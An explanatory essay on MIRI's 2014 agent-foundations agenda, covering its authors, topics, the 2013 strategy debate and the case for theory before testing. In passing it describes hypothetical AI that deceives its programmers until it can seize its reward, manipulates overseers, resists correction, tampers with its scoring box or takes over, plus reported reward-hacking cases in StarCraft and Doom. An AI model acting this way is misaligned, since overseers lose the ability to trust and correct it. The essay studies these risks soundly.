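# Why MIRI's 2014 research agenda put the theory of reliable agents before machine learning

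## The 2014 agenda and the terms it uses

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a list of open problems it wanted researchers to work on before anyone built a machine smarter than people. Most of the problems belong to mathematical logic, probability theory and decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good. The report barely covers machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data, although machine learning was already producing many of the field's best-known results. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote the report, argued that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. Researchers have debated that order ever since.

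### The institute and the authors

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and in 2013 it turned from public outreach towards mathematical research. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes the institute's core goal since early 2013 as helping to found a research field on the technical question of how to make sure that things go well once AI agents have very broad abilities and can repeatedly improve themselves. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014 and released 14 technical papers and reports. But it had started the year with several open problems and one full-time technical researcher, so most of that year's research effort went into attracting people and making the material easier to learn. According to the review, these two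 aims were the main motive for writing the agenda.

Soares and Fallenstein joined MIRI's staff in April 2014, eight months before the report came out. When MIRI (2014) announced their hiring that March, Fallenstein had already attended four of its workshops and contributed to several results. Soares, a former Google software engineer, had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for a workshop in December 2013. MIRI's *Our Team* credits him as the primary author of most of the agenda. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the report was written mainly for technical readers, including AI scientists. The post directed its less technical audience to the closing discussion.

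The team was still tiny in the summer of 2015, when Soares (2015) wrote in a fundraising appeal that a "three-person research team" had produced the past year's output. He counted three current researchers, with two more about to start. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, names the original three as Fallenstein, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. A fourth researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, arrived in March 2015, but Soares left research to become executive director that June, which presumably explains why the summer count was still three.

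### Agents, utility and proof

In AI, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings. Using the word did not commit anyone to a special theory. According to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), from the month after the agenda, AI research had focused on building intelligent agents for about twenty years.

The usual way to describe an agent's goals mathematically is a utility function, a rule U that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since an agent rarely knows what its action will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

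EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast road or a slow one. On the fast road it arrives on time with probability 0.9, which is worth 10, and breaks the parcel with probability 0.1, which is worth −20, so the expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7. On the slow road the parcel always arrives late but whole, worth 6. The robot takes the fast road. If its designers set a broken parcel at −40, the fast road falls to 5 and the robot takes the slow one, although nobody has touched the rule by which it chooses. The goal sits in U, and the machinery that pursues the goal is everything else. Much of the agenda's structure follows that division.

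The agenda defines superintelligence as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

A formal system consists of a fixed symbolic language, a set of starting statements (axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The agenda's standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it. A system is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction. Formal proof matters to the agenda because engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and MIRI thought an AI system might need something similar before it changed its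 own design.

Machine learning includes learning from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "cat" or "no cat", and reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after its actions and learns to behave in ways that bring more of it. By 2014, both increasingly used deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units. One such network won a large image-recognition contest in 2012, and at the end of 2013 researchers at the company DeepMind described another that learned several Atari video games from the screen and the score. These systems had narrow uses and could not hold a general conversation. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was not introduced until 2017.

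### Three questions and six topics

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They break the task of building one into three questions. The report has a part on each question, but in a different order.

| Question | Part of the agenda | Topics | Open problems stated |
|---|---|---|---|
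| How can designers create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? | Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | 8 |
| How can they ensure that the agent cooperates as they improve its design, given that its first version will contain mistakes? | Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility | 3 |
| How can they formally specify beneficial goals? | The value learning problem | Value learning | 4 |

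MIRI says the first part is the largest because it raises the most questions that people can make progress on now. MIRI also describes this part as the search for an architecture that is "alignable in the first place", since a system has to be able to pursue a goal reliably before it can be trusted to pursue a good one.

The agenda's four topics are easiest to understand in relation to the formula for expected utility, which leaves much undefined even though it looks complete.

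*Realistic world models.* The formula needs a set of possible outcomes and a starting probability for each. The best-known mathematical treatments put the agent outside its environment, exchanging signals with it, but a real agent runs on hardware inside the world it is modelling. The supporting paper is Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

*Decision theory.* P(o | a) has to describe what would happen if the agent did a, including when a is an action it will not take. If the agent is a fixed program, it is unclear what it means to suppose that its output is different. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

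*Logical uncertainty* arises when an agent knows every relevant rule but lacks the computing time to work out what follows from them. Standard probability theory does not account for this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its hypotheses. *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, by the same two authors, covers the topic.

An agent needs *Vingean reflection* when it considers building a smarter agent or becoming one. It has to judge the result without predicting everything its successor will do, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be smarter. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee the behaviour of greater intelligences. Fallenstein and Soares wrote the supporting paper, *Vingean Reflection*.

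Each of the remaining two topics has its own part. An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to resist or manipulate attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, is about how to design such an agent. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* is about an agent's goals. The set has eight papers, including the overview and an annotated bibliography.

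### Two titles and an undated revision

The overview has two main versions. The first came out on 23 December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced it; a few of the supporting papers followed in 2015. The second is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). It adds an early section on the choice of problems, shortens the discussion at the end and changes some wording. The part on goals is headed "Value Specification", and Fallenstein's first name is now given as "Benya". The second version keeps the report number, 2014–8, and has no revision date.

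The date of the revision therefore has to come from other evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, still used the old title on 18 March 2015 in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He also gave the question about cooperation in its old form, with "mistakes in the initial version" where the revision has "mistakes in early AI systems". The new title appears in an update that MIRI added to its announcement on 15 July 2016, so the revision most likely falls between those two dates. The new title probably dates from near the end of that period, because MIRI chose it to distinguish this agenda from a second one, on advanced machine-learning systems, that it was about to pursue in parallel.

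The revised prose could be older than its title. The reference list contains nothing later than early 2015 and still lists a paper for a workshop at a January 2015 conference as forthcoming. This is weak evidence, since people who rewrite a text often leave its references unchanged.

Two weeks after the update, Bourgon explained the new name a little differently, saying that MIRI wanted to emphasise that the agenda takes one specific approach to alignment and that others are possible. Soares had made the same point to donors the previous summer, writing that the agenda was "not the only approach available" and that he would gladly fund a second team working from another angle. The overview appeared under its new title in 2017 as a chapter in the Springer anthology *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.

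A quotation from the agenda dated 2014 may contain words that the authors wrote later, because MIRI's web page for the whole set of papers, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists the overview under its later title with the year 2014. Even the version with the old title changed slightly after its release. The introduction in the December announcement calls a theoretical understanding of why a system is aligned "necessary", while the copy of the report on MIRI's website calls it "important".

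### What the agenda has to do with learning

In the last part of the report, which covers goals, Soares and Fallenstein propose that an agent could learn values from training data. They call writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and compare it to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write down a workable rule for that, but people can build a system that learns to do it from examples. So the question of how to "formally specify beneficial goals" is not a call to write human values down in logical notation, and Soares and Fallenstein do not rank that approach above methods by which a machine might learn.

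The agenda then raises problems about learning. One is what form the training data should take. Another is that the data may leave out something important. For example, a system trained on scenes of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad" might conclude that what matters is human-shaped objects with happy expressions, and build simple animatronic figures. The agenda therefore calls for methods by which a system could notice what its examples leave open and ask its operators about it. It also describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward that the person seems to be pursuing, as a good start.

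MIRI did not put this part first in practice either. Bourgon describes value learning as a low priority in 2015, when MIRI expected and made limited progress on it. Muehlhauser's post may have given general readers a different impression, because its two example problems are corrigibility and value learning, and it omits the four topics that take up most of the report.

Neither version of the overview contains the terms "neural network" or "deep learning", and "machine learning" appears in each only in the reference list, in the name of a conference. Reinforcement learning, apart from the inverse kind, comes up in a warning that an agent punished for trying to seize control of its reward signal would learn to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. The one experiment described with an automated search process dates from 2002 and used a genetic algorithm, a program that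 improves designs by repeated variation and selection. MIRI explains on its web page that it concentrates on concepts and theory because people know little about how smarter-than-human systems will work. The animatronics example fits that policy, since it would apply to any system that generalises from labelled scenes, whether or not it contains a neural network.

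## What MIRI said about self-improving AI before the agenda

MIRI turned to mathematics almost two years before it published the agenda. In between, its leaders publicly explained the decision several times, but they did not all give the same reasons. Yudkowsky thought one self-improving machine would probably determine the future. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, was less sure what would happen, and several of his reasons had nothing to do with self-improvement.

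### The turn to mathematics

Yudkowsky once assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral. According to MIRI's later account of its history, he abandoned that assumption and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about the risks from AI.

In early 2013, MIRI decided to do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for an AI that has humane values and stays stable as it improves itself (MIRI, 2013). It called an open problem mathematical if people could already state it clearly, and philosophical if they could not. It counted extrapolating human values as a philosophical problem and the Löbian obstacle as a mathematical one. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that relies on formal proof cannot, without inconsistency, trust every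 proof of a successor that uses the same logic. MIRI hoped to turn philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for the concept of information.

MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics were mostly practical. Few people could do good research on strategy (how AI will develop and what to do about it), so more funding could not easily produce more of it. Yudkowsky had already done much of the existing technical work. Mathematicians could also work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. Muehlhauser's *Greetings from The Executive Director* gives the example of Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, who commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop also cost only about $5,000. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI released roughly as much public research on Friendly AI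 that year as in all earlier years combined.

These reasons to prefer mathematics over strategy are for people who already think Friendly AI matters. For undecided donors, MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) sketched a broader argument, starting from philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is how the very long-term future goes.

### Five theses and two lemmas

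Yudkowsky set out the reasons for worrying about self-improving AI in the first place in May 2013, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The theses are factual claims:

1. Intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could start a feedback loop of further improvement. In Yudkowsky's version, a smart enough AI can make large gains quickly, for instance by improving its own algorithms or getting hold of more computers, and can use those gains to make others. It reaches a very high level before the quick gains run out.
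2. Orthogonality. Almost any goal can go together with high intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues for this by construction. Take a system that predicts very well how many paperclips each action would lead to, and connect it to machinery that carries out the action with the highest number. The result is a capable agent that pursues nothing but paperclips.
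3. Convergent instrumental goals. Matter and energy help with most goals, so agents with very different aims will seek the same resources. An AI could therefore destroy people without having anything against them.
4. Complexity of value. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For human preferences that length is large, even after philosophers have idealised them, so a goal picked at random will almost certainly miss them.
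5. Fragility of value. An AI with 90% of human values might produce almost none of what people care about. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who share nearly all our values but hardly get bored. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience.

If human values are complex and fragile, programmers cannot supply them as a list of good-sounding ideas. An AI with the goal of making people happy might turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. Yudkowsky concluded that designers need what Bostrom called indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people would want if, say, they knew everything it knew and understood their own decisions.

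The other lemma is that Friendliness requires a large but limited amount of extra work. Orthogonality implies that an AI with good goals can exist, but its builders have to get the goals right and make the rest of the system clean enough to preserve them through "a billion sequential self-modifications". Yudkowsky thought the second task was probably the more important. An intelligence explosion does not require a system that clean. It might start from programs that rewrite themselves by a genetic algorithm and do not preserve goals at all, so a careless project could start one with less understanding than a careful project would need.

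MIRI put research ahead of stopping bad actors because nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, so good intentions would not have helped. Yudkowsky also hoped that if two teams both got indirect normativity right, it would make little difference that one had kinder researchers. MIRI could not describe a solution even for a computer with infinite processing power. Such basic research takes a long time, so MIRI wanted to start as early as possible.

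Yudkowsky also concluded that a Friendly AI project would need some advantage over its rivals, because otherwise a sloppier project would finish first. Early research makes sense if stable, beneficial goals are hard to achieve and people may run out of time to work them out. To argue for one project with a lead, Yudkowsky also needed the single-system premise, that one self-improving system will settle the outcome and must therefore be right before anyone starts it. He had stated most of that premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he wrote that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine what happens to intelligent life from Earth.

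### When gains produce further gains

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is mainly about how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky introduces the question with a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

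As a simple example, suppose an AI's first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each gain makes possible another gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on. The total passes 1,800 by the twentieth round and grows without limit.

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. The world economy also reinvests its gains, with a k slightly above 1, but people need years to build a chip factory. An AI could rewrite its software or rent more servers much sooner. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months, and the researchers who design them start to run on those computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. He does not believe the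 figure, but he thinks researchers who can speed themselves up should beat any trend set by people with unchanging brains.

The main counterargument is that most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Then w units of work return only log(w), and reinvesting that return hardly helps. With w = 100 and logarithms to base 10, the return is 2 in the first round and about 2.009 in every later round. Chess programs behave somewhat like this when they get more hardware but no better algorithms.

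Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. The economist Robin Hanson distrusted reasoning from abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as farming and industry, and expected an economy that would double in a week to a month. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons work for projects that closely resemble past ones, but that everyone who tries them on AI picks a different comparison. He conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. The evolutionary record is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it cannot show how quickly a program could improve itself. The paper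 presents the growth question as an open problem.

A fast explosion could still involve many systems. Yudkowsky describes two extremes. In the local one, a few secretive projects build systems too different to exchange improvements, and a lead of seven days grows until the leading AI can shut its competitors down. In the global one, many similar AIs trade improvements and none gets far ahead. He leaned towards the local case, mostly because he expected very large returns, though Hanson had persuaded him that the global case was "not completely unthinkable". He did not think the need for theory depended entirely on there being one winner, since he wrote that even in the global case somebody has to solve the technical problem of Friendliness before the whole population of AIs takes off.

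Bostrom went through the same questions at greater length in *Superintelligence*, which the agenda cites throughout. He writes the speed at which a system's intelligence I grows as

dI/dt = O / R

where O is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Once the system does most of the work itself, O rises along with I. Growth is then exponential if R stays constant, and slows down only if R rises faster than O.

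A project has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources would let it take complete control of the world. Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how fast the takeoff is. If the takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. Bostrom takes the single-winner outcome very seriously, but he also devotes a chapter to futures with many competing powers.

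### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three people who shared many of their concerns but doubted their plans. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published an edited transcript (MIRI, 2014) and a summary, approved by all five, of their disagreements.

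Yudkowsky's main worry was what he called context change. Suppose an AI has made people happy 10,000 times, and its only way of doing so was to make them smile. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiley faces directly, and it fills the world with them without making anyone happy. The programmers had good statistics about its behaviour but did not know its goal. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee for new cases of the same kind, but a superintelligence would face situations that no trial had included. Each time it modified itself, an error could also change its purpose permanently.

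Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, and that a system that could not cope with that would break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world first, and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky answered that a working system can notice a false belief because it leads to bad predictions, but that with a wrong goal "reality doesn't bite back". In his example, the programmers had misunderstood the AI, which understood perfectly well that smiles are not happiness.

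That is a good reply to the claim that a competent system would correct itself, but it does not settle whether the programmers could have found the goal by looking inside the system. Amodei thought this was the main point in dispute. Yudkowsky agreed that Friendly AI would be much easier if AI systems' internals turned out to be more transparent than he expected. But he thought developers first find something that works, only then try to understand it, and use it anyway if it is hard to understand.

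The speed of takeoff mattered to him because a fast takeoff would take away the warnings. He said he would have been much more optimistic if he had expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on a chart. Steinhardt did not think that AIs below human level would have a huge impact on the development of later ones. He suggested that self-modification was one of several useful ways to think about AI.

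Karnofsky objected that the others kept discussing an AI whose designers give it a utility function and then press "go". He expected many opportunities to test and learn before anyone was in that position. Yudkowsky said that nobody had to press "go" deliberately, and that people would build a system they did not understand, which would eventually turn the world into paperclips. In the careful project he pictured, people would check the system throughout its development and press "Run" only when a well-defined calculation showed that more supervision would make things worse. So the system had to be right before its makers let it act alone, which could be some time after they first switched on parts of it.

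Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to a careless project thirty years later. He thought the people who built the AI would have to care about safety from the beginning, though they did not have to be at MIRI. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. He thought it needed a whole academic field, like string theory, and pointed out that governments had taken control of dangerous technologies before. Yudkowsky said he would like that plan better if he could picture the world going, in five years, from nobody knowing how to build an AI with general human-level abilities (AGI) to everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser agreed that it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world did, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had much of an answer.

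Karnofsky also doubted that early theory would help. He accepted that the philosophical problems were real, but he wanted to wait for better AI tools and delegate the problems to them instead of having people solve them first. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky replied in the summary that AI might develop too fast to leave time for using good tools once they existed, and that an AI helpful enough for this work might not be safe. In the conversation he added that people cannot approximate a solution they are unable to describe. He compared trying to do so to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with infinite computing power.

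Amodei proposed an AI that explains its plans step by step and gets feedback from people, perhaps for a limited number of rounds to give it less chance to manipulate them. Yudkowsky thought manipulation would be useful for almost any goal and that its absence was very hard to define. An AI asked for a way to cure malaria might provide a design containing a second, small AI, with a label like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei expected the first AI's printed predictions to reveal the second, since the future would look different with it than without it, but they left the point unresolved.

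Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was looking for a different architecture because it wanted guarantees, as engineers do for autopilots. Yudkowsky was comfortable with statistical learning at its current level of power, especially in parts of a system that only form beliefs, such as vision, but a learned component that controlled self-modification frightened him. He was less well informed about where the field was going. When he suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

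Yudkowsky did not consider the Löbian obstacle a major barrier to AI, and he thought a future theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start working on. Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function that it does not yet know. Yudkowsky expected goals to be about 10% of the work, and the other 90% to be building the rest of the AI so that its goals survived self-improvement. The agenda likewise gives more space to reliable design than to goals.

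### Muehlhauser's own reasons

Muehlhauser told the group that his reasons for technical work were more varied than Yudkowsky's. He agreed that somebody had to start and that nobody else would. He also expected the research to teach MIRI things about strategy that it could not learn by reasoning alone, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than an ordinary AGI. Technical problems got more attention from academics and attracted very able people, whom he wanted to think about strategy as well. Other organisations had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on outreach and rationality training.

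Muehlhauser went further in a second conversation with Steinhardt, on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He thought that program synthesis, in which software generates programs to meet a formal specification, might be even more useful than decision theory, though he was not sure. Steinhardt agreed, and doubted that decision theory was relevant at all. Muehlhauser imagined an AI with a small, formally verified core, surrounded by whatever methods worked for vision and movement. His model was seL4, an operating system core that researchers had formally verified.

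Steinhardt recommended starting with today's systems and gradually moving to more complex ones. Muehlhauser thought this could produce useful ideas but expected self-improving AGI to be a different kind of problem, partly because people could not simply "test it, turn it off, tweak it, test it again". His view on this was close to Yudkowsky's. When Steinhardt questioned whether anyone needed to prove that AI systems were safe, Muehlhauser replied that the ordinary case for verifying safety-critical software does not depend "on anything about planetary stakes". Steinhardt thought MIRI would persuade more researchers with that kind of argument, because he himself considered the safety problem very important despite rejecting some of MIRI's views on self-improving AI.

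By the summer, academics who found the subject important were asking MIRI what they and their students could do about it. In June 2014, Muehlhauser wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* that MIRI was already developing a technical agenda for them.

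## Why theory was to come before testing

Soares and Fallenstein give their main reason for putting theory first in about a page, at the start of the agenda's part on reliable design. They do not number the steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. An intelligent search process in the real world can use resources in ways that nobody expected.
2. Testers reproduce only the conditions they think matter, so a system can pass its tests and still fail in use.
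3. A smarter-than-human system might find plans beyond its programmers' experience and imagination, which makes unexpected solutions more likely.
4. If such a system is not aligned, it could do catastrophic damage.
5. Extensive tests, together with a gut feeling that the system will go on working, are therefore not enough. Its makers also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well.
6. A formal understanding consists of a precise account of the problem the system is meant to solve, and a precise account of why this particular system should solve it.

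Nobody in 2014 could explain why a particular smarter-than-human system would work, because no such system existed. Soares and Fallenstein thought people could already work on describing the problem, which is the aim of most of their questions about reliable design. They did not expect theory to replace tests, and Soares later called extensive testing essential.

The argument also depends on the unlisted assumption that an early description of the problem will help the people who eventually build the system, perhaps decades later. Soares and Fallenstein support this assumption with the history of chess programs. Their evidence that search is unpredictable comes from electronics.

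### The circuit that became a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz) without any capacitors. Layzell put ten transistors on a board full of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm on a PC chose the switch settings, measured the real circuit that resulted, and bred new settings from those that scored best. For any frequency f above 60 Hz, the score was

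score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. If every reading is 25 kHz, the second term is 25 × k. If the readings range from 20 to 30 kHz with the same average, it is about 16.7 × k. The 20 readings covered only two thousandths of a second in total. Layzell added a because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance. It rewarded any strong output, even noise, which gave the search something to build on.

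Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these circuits functioned. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. When they simulated the circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, it did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, which displays how a voltage changes over time, their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which they picked up because the tracks printed on the board acted as an aerial. The signal was steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a high score.

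Bird and Layzell counted this as a success, because they were studying how new senses evolve. They argued that no simulation could have produced the radio, since people who write simulations include only what they think is relevant. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about a virtual circuit board.

The radio is weak evidence about testing, though, because Layzell had deliberately rewarded noise and the oscilloscope exposed the problem. A better theory of oscillators would not have prevented it either. Engineers already know precisely what an oscillator is, and Layzell rewarded something else only because the search could not get started otherwise.

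Some of the real oscillators fit the argument better. They produced the right frequency and passed their test, but they depended on a condition nobody had thought to vary, and they stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Layzell had also evolved earlier circuits that worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Testing those circuits with the oscilloscope alone would not have revealed the problem.

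Soares got one detail wrong when he retold the story on MIRI's blog in 2015. He wrote that the algorithm avoided the board's "built-in capacitors", but the experimenters had left capacitors out on purpose, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confirms.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour, mostly from machine learning. In one, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The program got a high score by moving in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, but this depended on errors in the imitation and would have failed in the real game. In another, researchers trained programs to fight battles in *StarCraft II*. Scores rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The programs had learned to leave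 the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

A collection of surprises cannot show how common surprises are. Still, Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in a reward function, and advise against trusting a new reward function even after extensive experiments. They recommend rigorous, repeated testing and do not ask for a formal theory first. So researchers can accept the first two steps of the agenda's argument and still reject its conclusion.

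### Poe, Shannon and chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, which its exhibitor presented as a machine that played chess. Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears could carry out the calculations in Charles Babbage's machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not dictate the next move. Even if it dictated one player's move, he argued, the opponent would still have a choice.

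Shannon answered this in 1950 by explaining how a machine could choose. It would trace every legal move from the present position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on, until every line of play ended in a win, a draw or a loss. It would then work backwards, valuing each position by the best continuation when it is the machine's turn, and by the continuation that is worst for the machine when it is the opponent's turn. Suppose the opponent can draw or lose after move A, and can win or lose after move B. A good opponent would draw after A and win after B, so the machine should play A.

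No computer can work through the whole tree for chess. Practical programs look some moves ahead and use rules of thumb, such as counting the pieces, to estimate the value of the positions they reach. But programmers who know about the tree know that they are estimating the value a complete search would give. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it is much easier to design a trustworthy rule of thumb after working out what it should approximate. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They meant more by an account of the problem than a statement of the goal. Poe presumably knew that the goal of chess was checkmate, but he still lacked such an account.

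Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules list every legal move. Nothing outside the rules, such as a soldering iron, can interfere, and Shannon could describe the whole problem on paper. An agent in the physical world has no such list of possible moves. Chess programmers can also learn from failure safely, since a bad rule of thumb only loses games.

### What brute force could not solve

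In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Soares turned the chess story into a method for finding gaps in theory. He asked what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal. Like Yudkowsky in the 2013 conversation, he doubted that programmers who could not describe a solution even for a computer the size of Jupiter were ready to approximate one.

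Soares used this question to divide the open problems in AI into two classes. Researchers know how to solve the first class by brute force, which means trying every possibility with unlimited computing power, and only need a practical substitute. Nobody knows even an impractical solution to the second class, which is the one MIRI chose to work on.

Soares gives computer vision as an example of a problem with a brute-force solution. The task is set by an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it, waits for answers, scores them for accuracy and starts again. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some limit of complexity, as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard hypotheses that did not fit the box's past behaviour and give simpler ones more weight. If two remained, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the first might predict a score of 1 for "cat" and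 0 for "dog", and the second the reverse. The expected score would then be 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", so the program would answer "cat". The same method would work for questions about a conversation. Soares describes it as a bounded version of AIXI, an idealised agent invented by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

The box has to be indestructible because the program uses each hypothesis only to predict a score and never checks how the score is produced. Suppose the program could also control a robot arm, and both hypotheses predicted a score of 100 if the arm forced the box open and changed its settings. The same calculation would then favour breaking the box. Brute force works when the score comes from a source the program cannot tamper with. Programmers would still need another way to make a machine pursue something in the world itself, such as producing as much diamond as possible.

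Soares did not expect anyone to run the brute-force programs. He wanted the concepts that people develop while working them out, and he used probability theory to show what such concepts are good for. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

If a hypothesis starts with a probability P(h) of zero, no data will raise it. Someone who knows this can look at a system's starting probabilities and identify things it will never learn, without running a test. Soares believed that much of this kind of AI theory was still missing. He also reported that the founders of DeepMind had counted Shane Legg's thesis, which develops a theory of how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle, among four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI.

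### Approximation and experiment

Jacob Cannell, who commented on the LessWrong version, thought that Soares had the wrong kind of science in mind. He compared machine learning with computer graphics, where programmers combine a few general principles with many special-case approximations. They find new techniques by intuition and judge them by experiment, without proving that they are better than old ones. In such a field there is no right answer, only approximations that differ in quality and in how much computation they need. Cannell also thought that assuming unlimited computing power could be misleading. To simulate an infinite universe, for example, a programmer needs a method whose computation does not depend on the size of the universe, rather than a bigger computer.

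Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, suspected that MIRI was studying a problem that only idealised agents have. An agent with infinite computing power can use a single model of the world that is detailed down to the atoms. A real agent has to switch between rough and detailed models as the situation requires. Sotala thought that experimental machine learning was the best way to find out how to do this, and that AGI researchers would have to solve it anyway.

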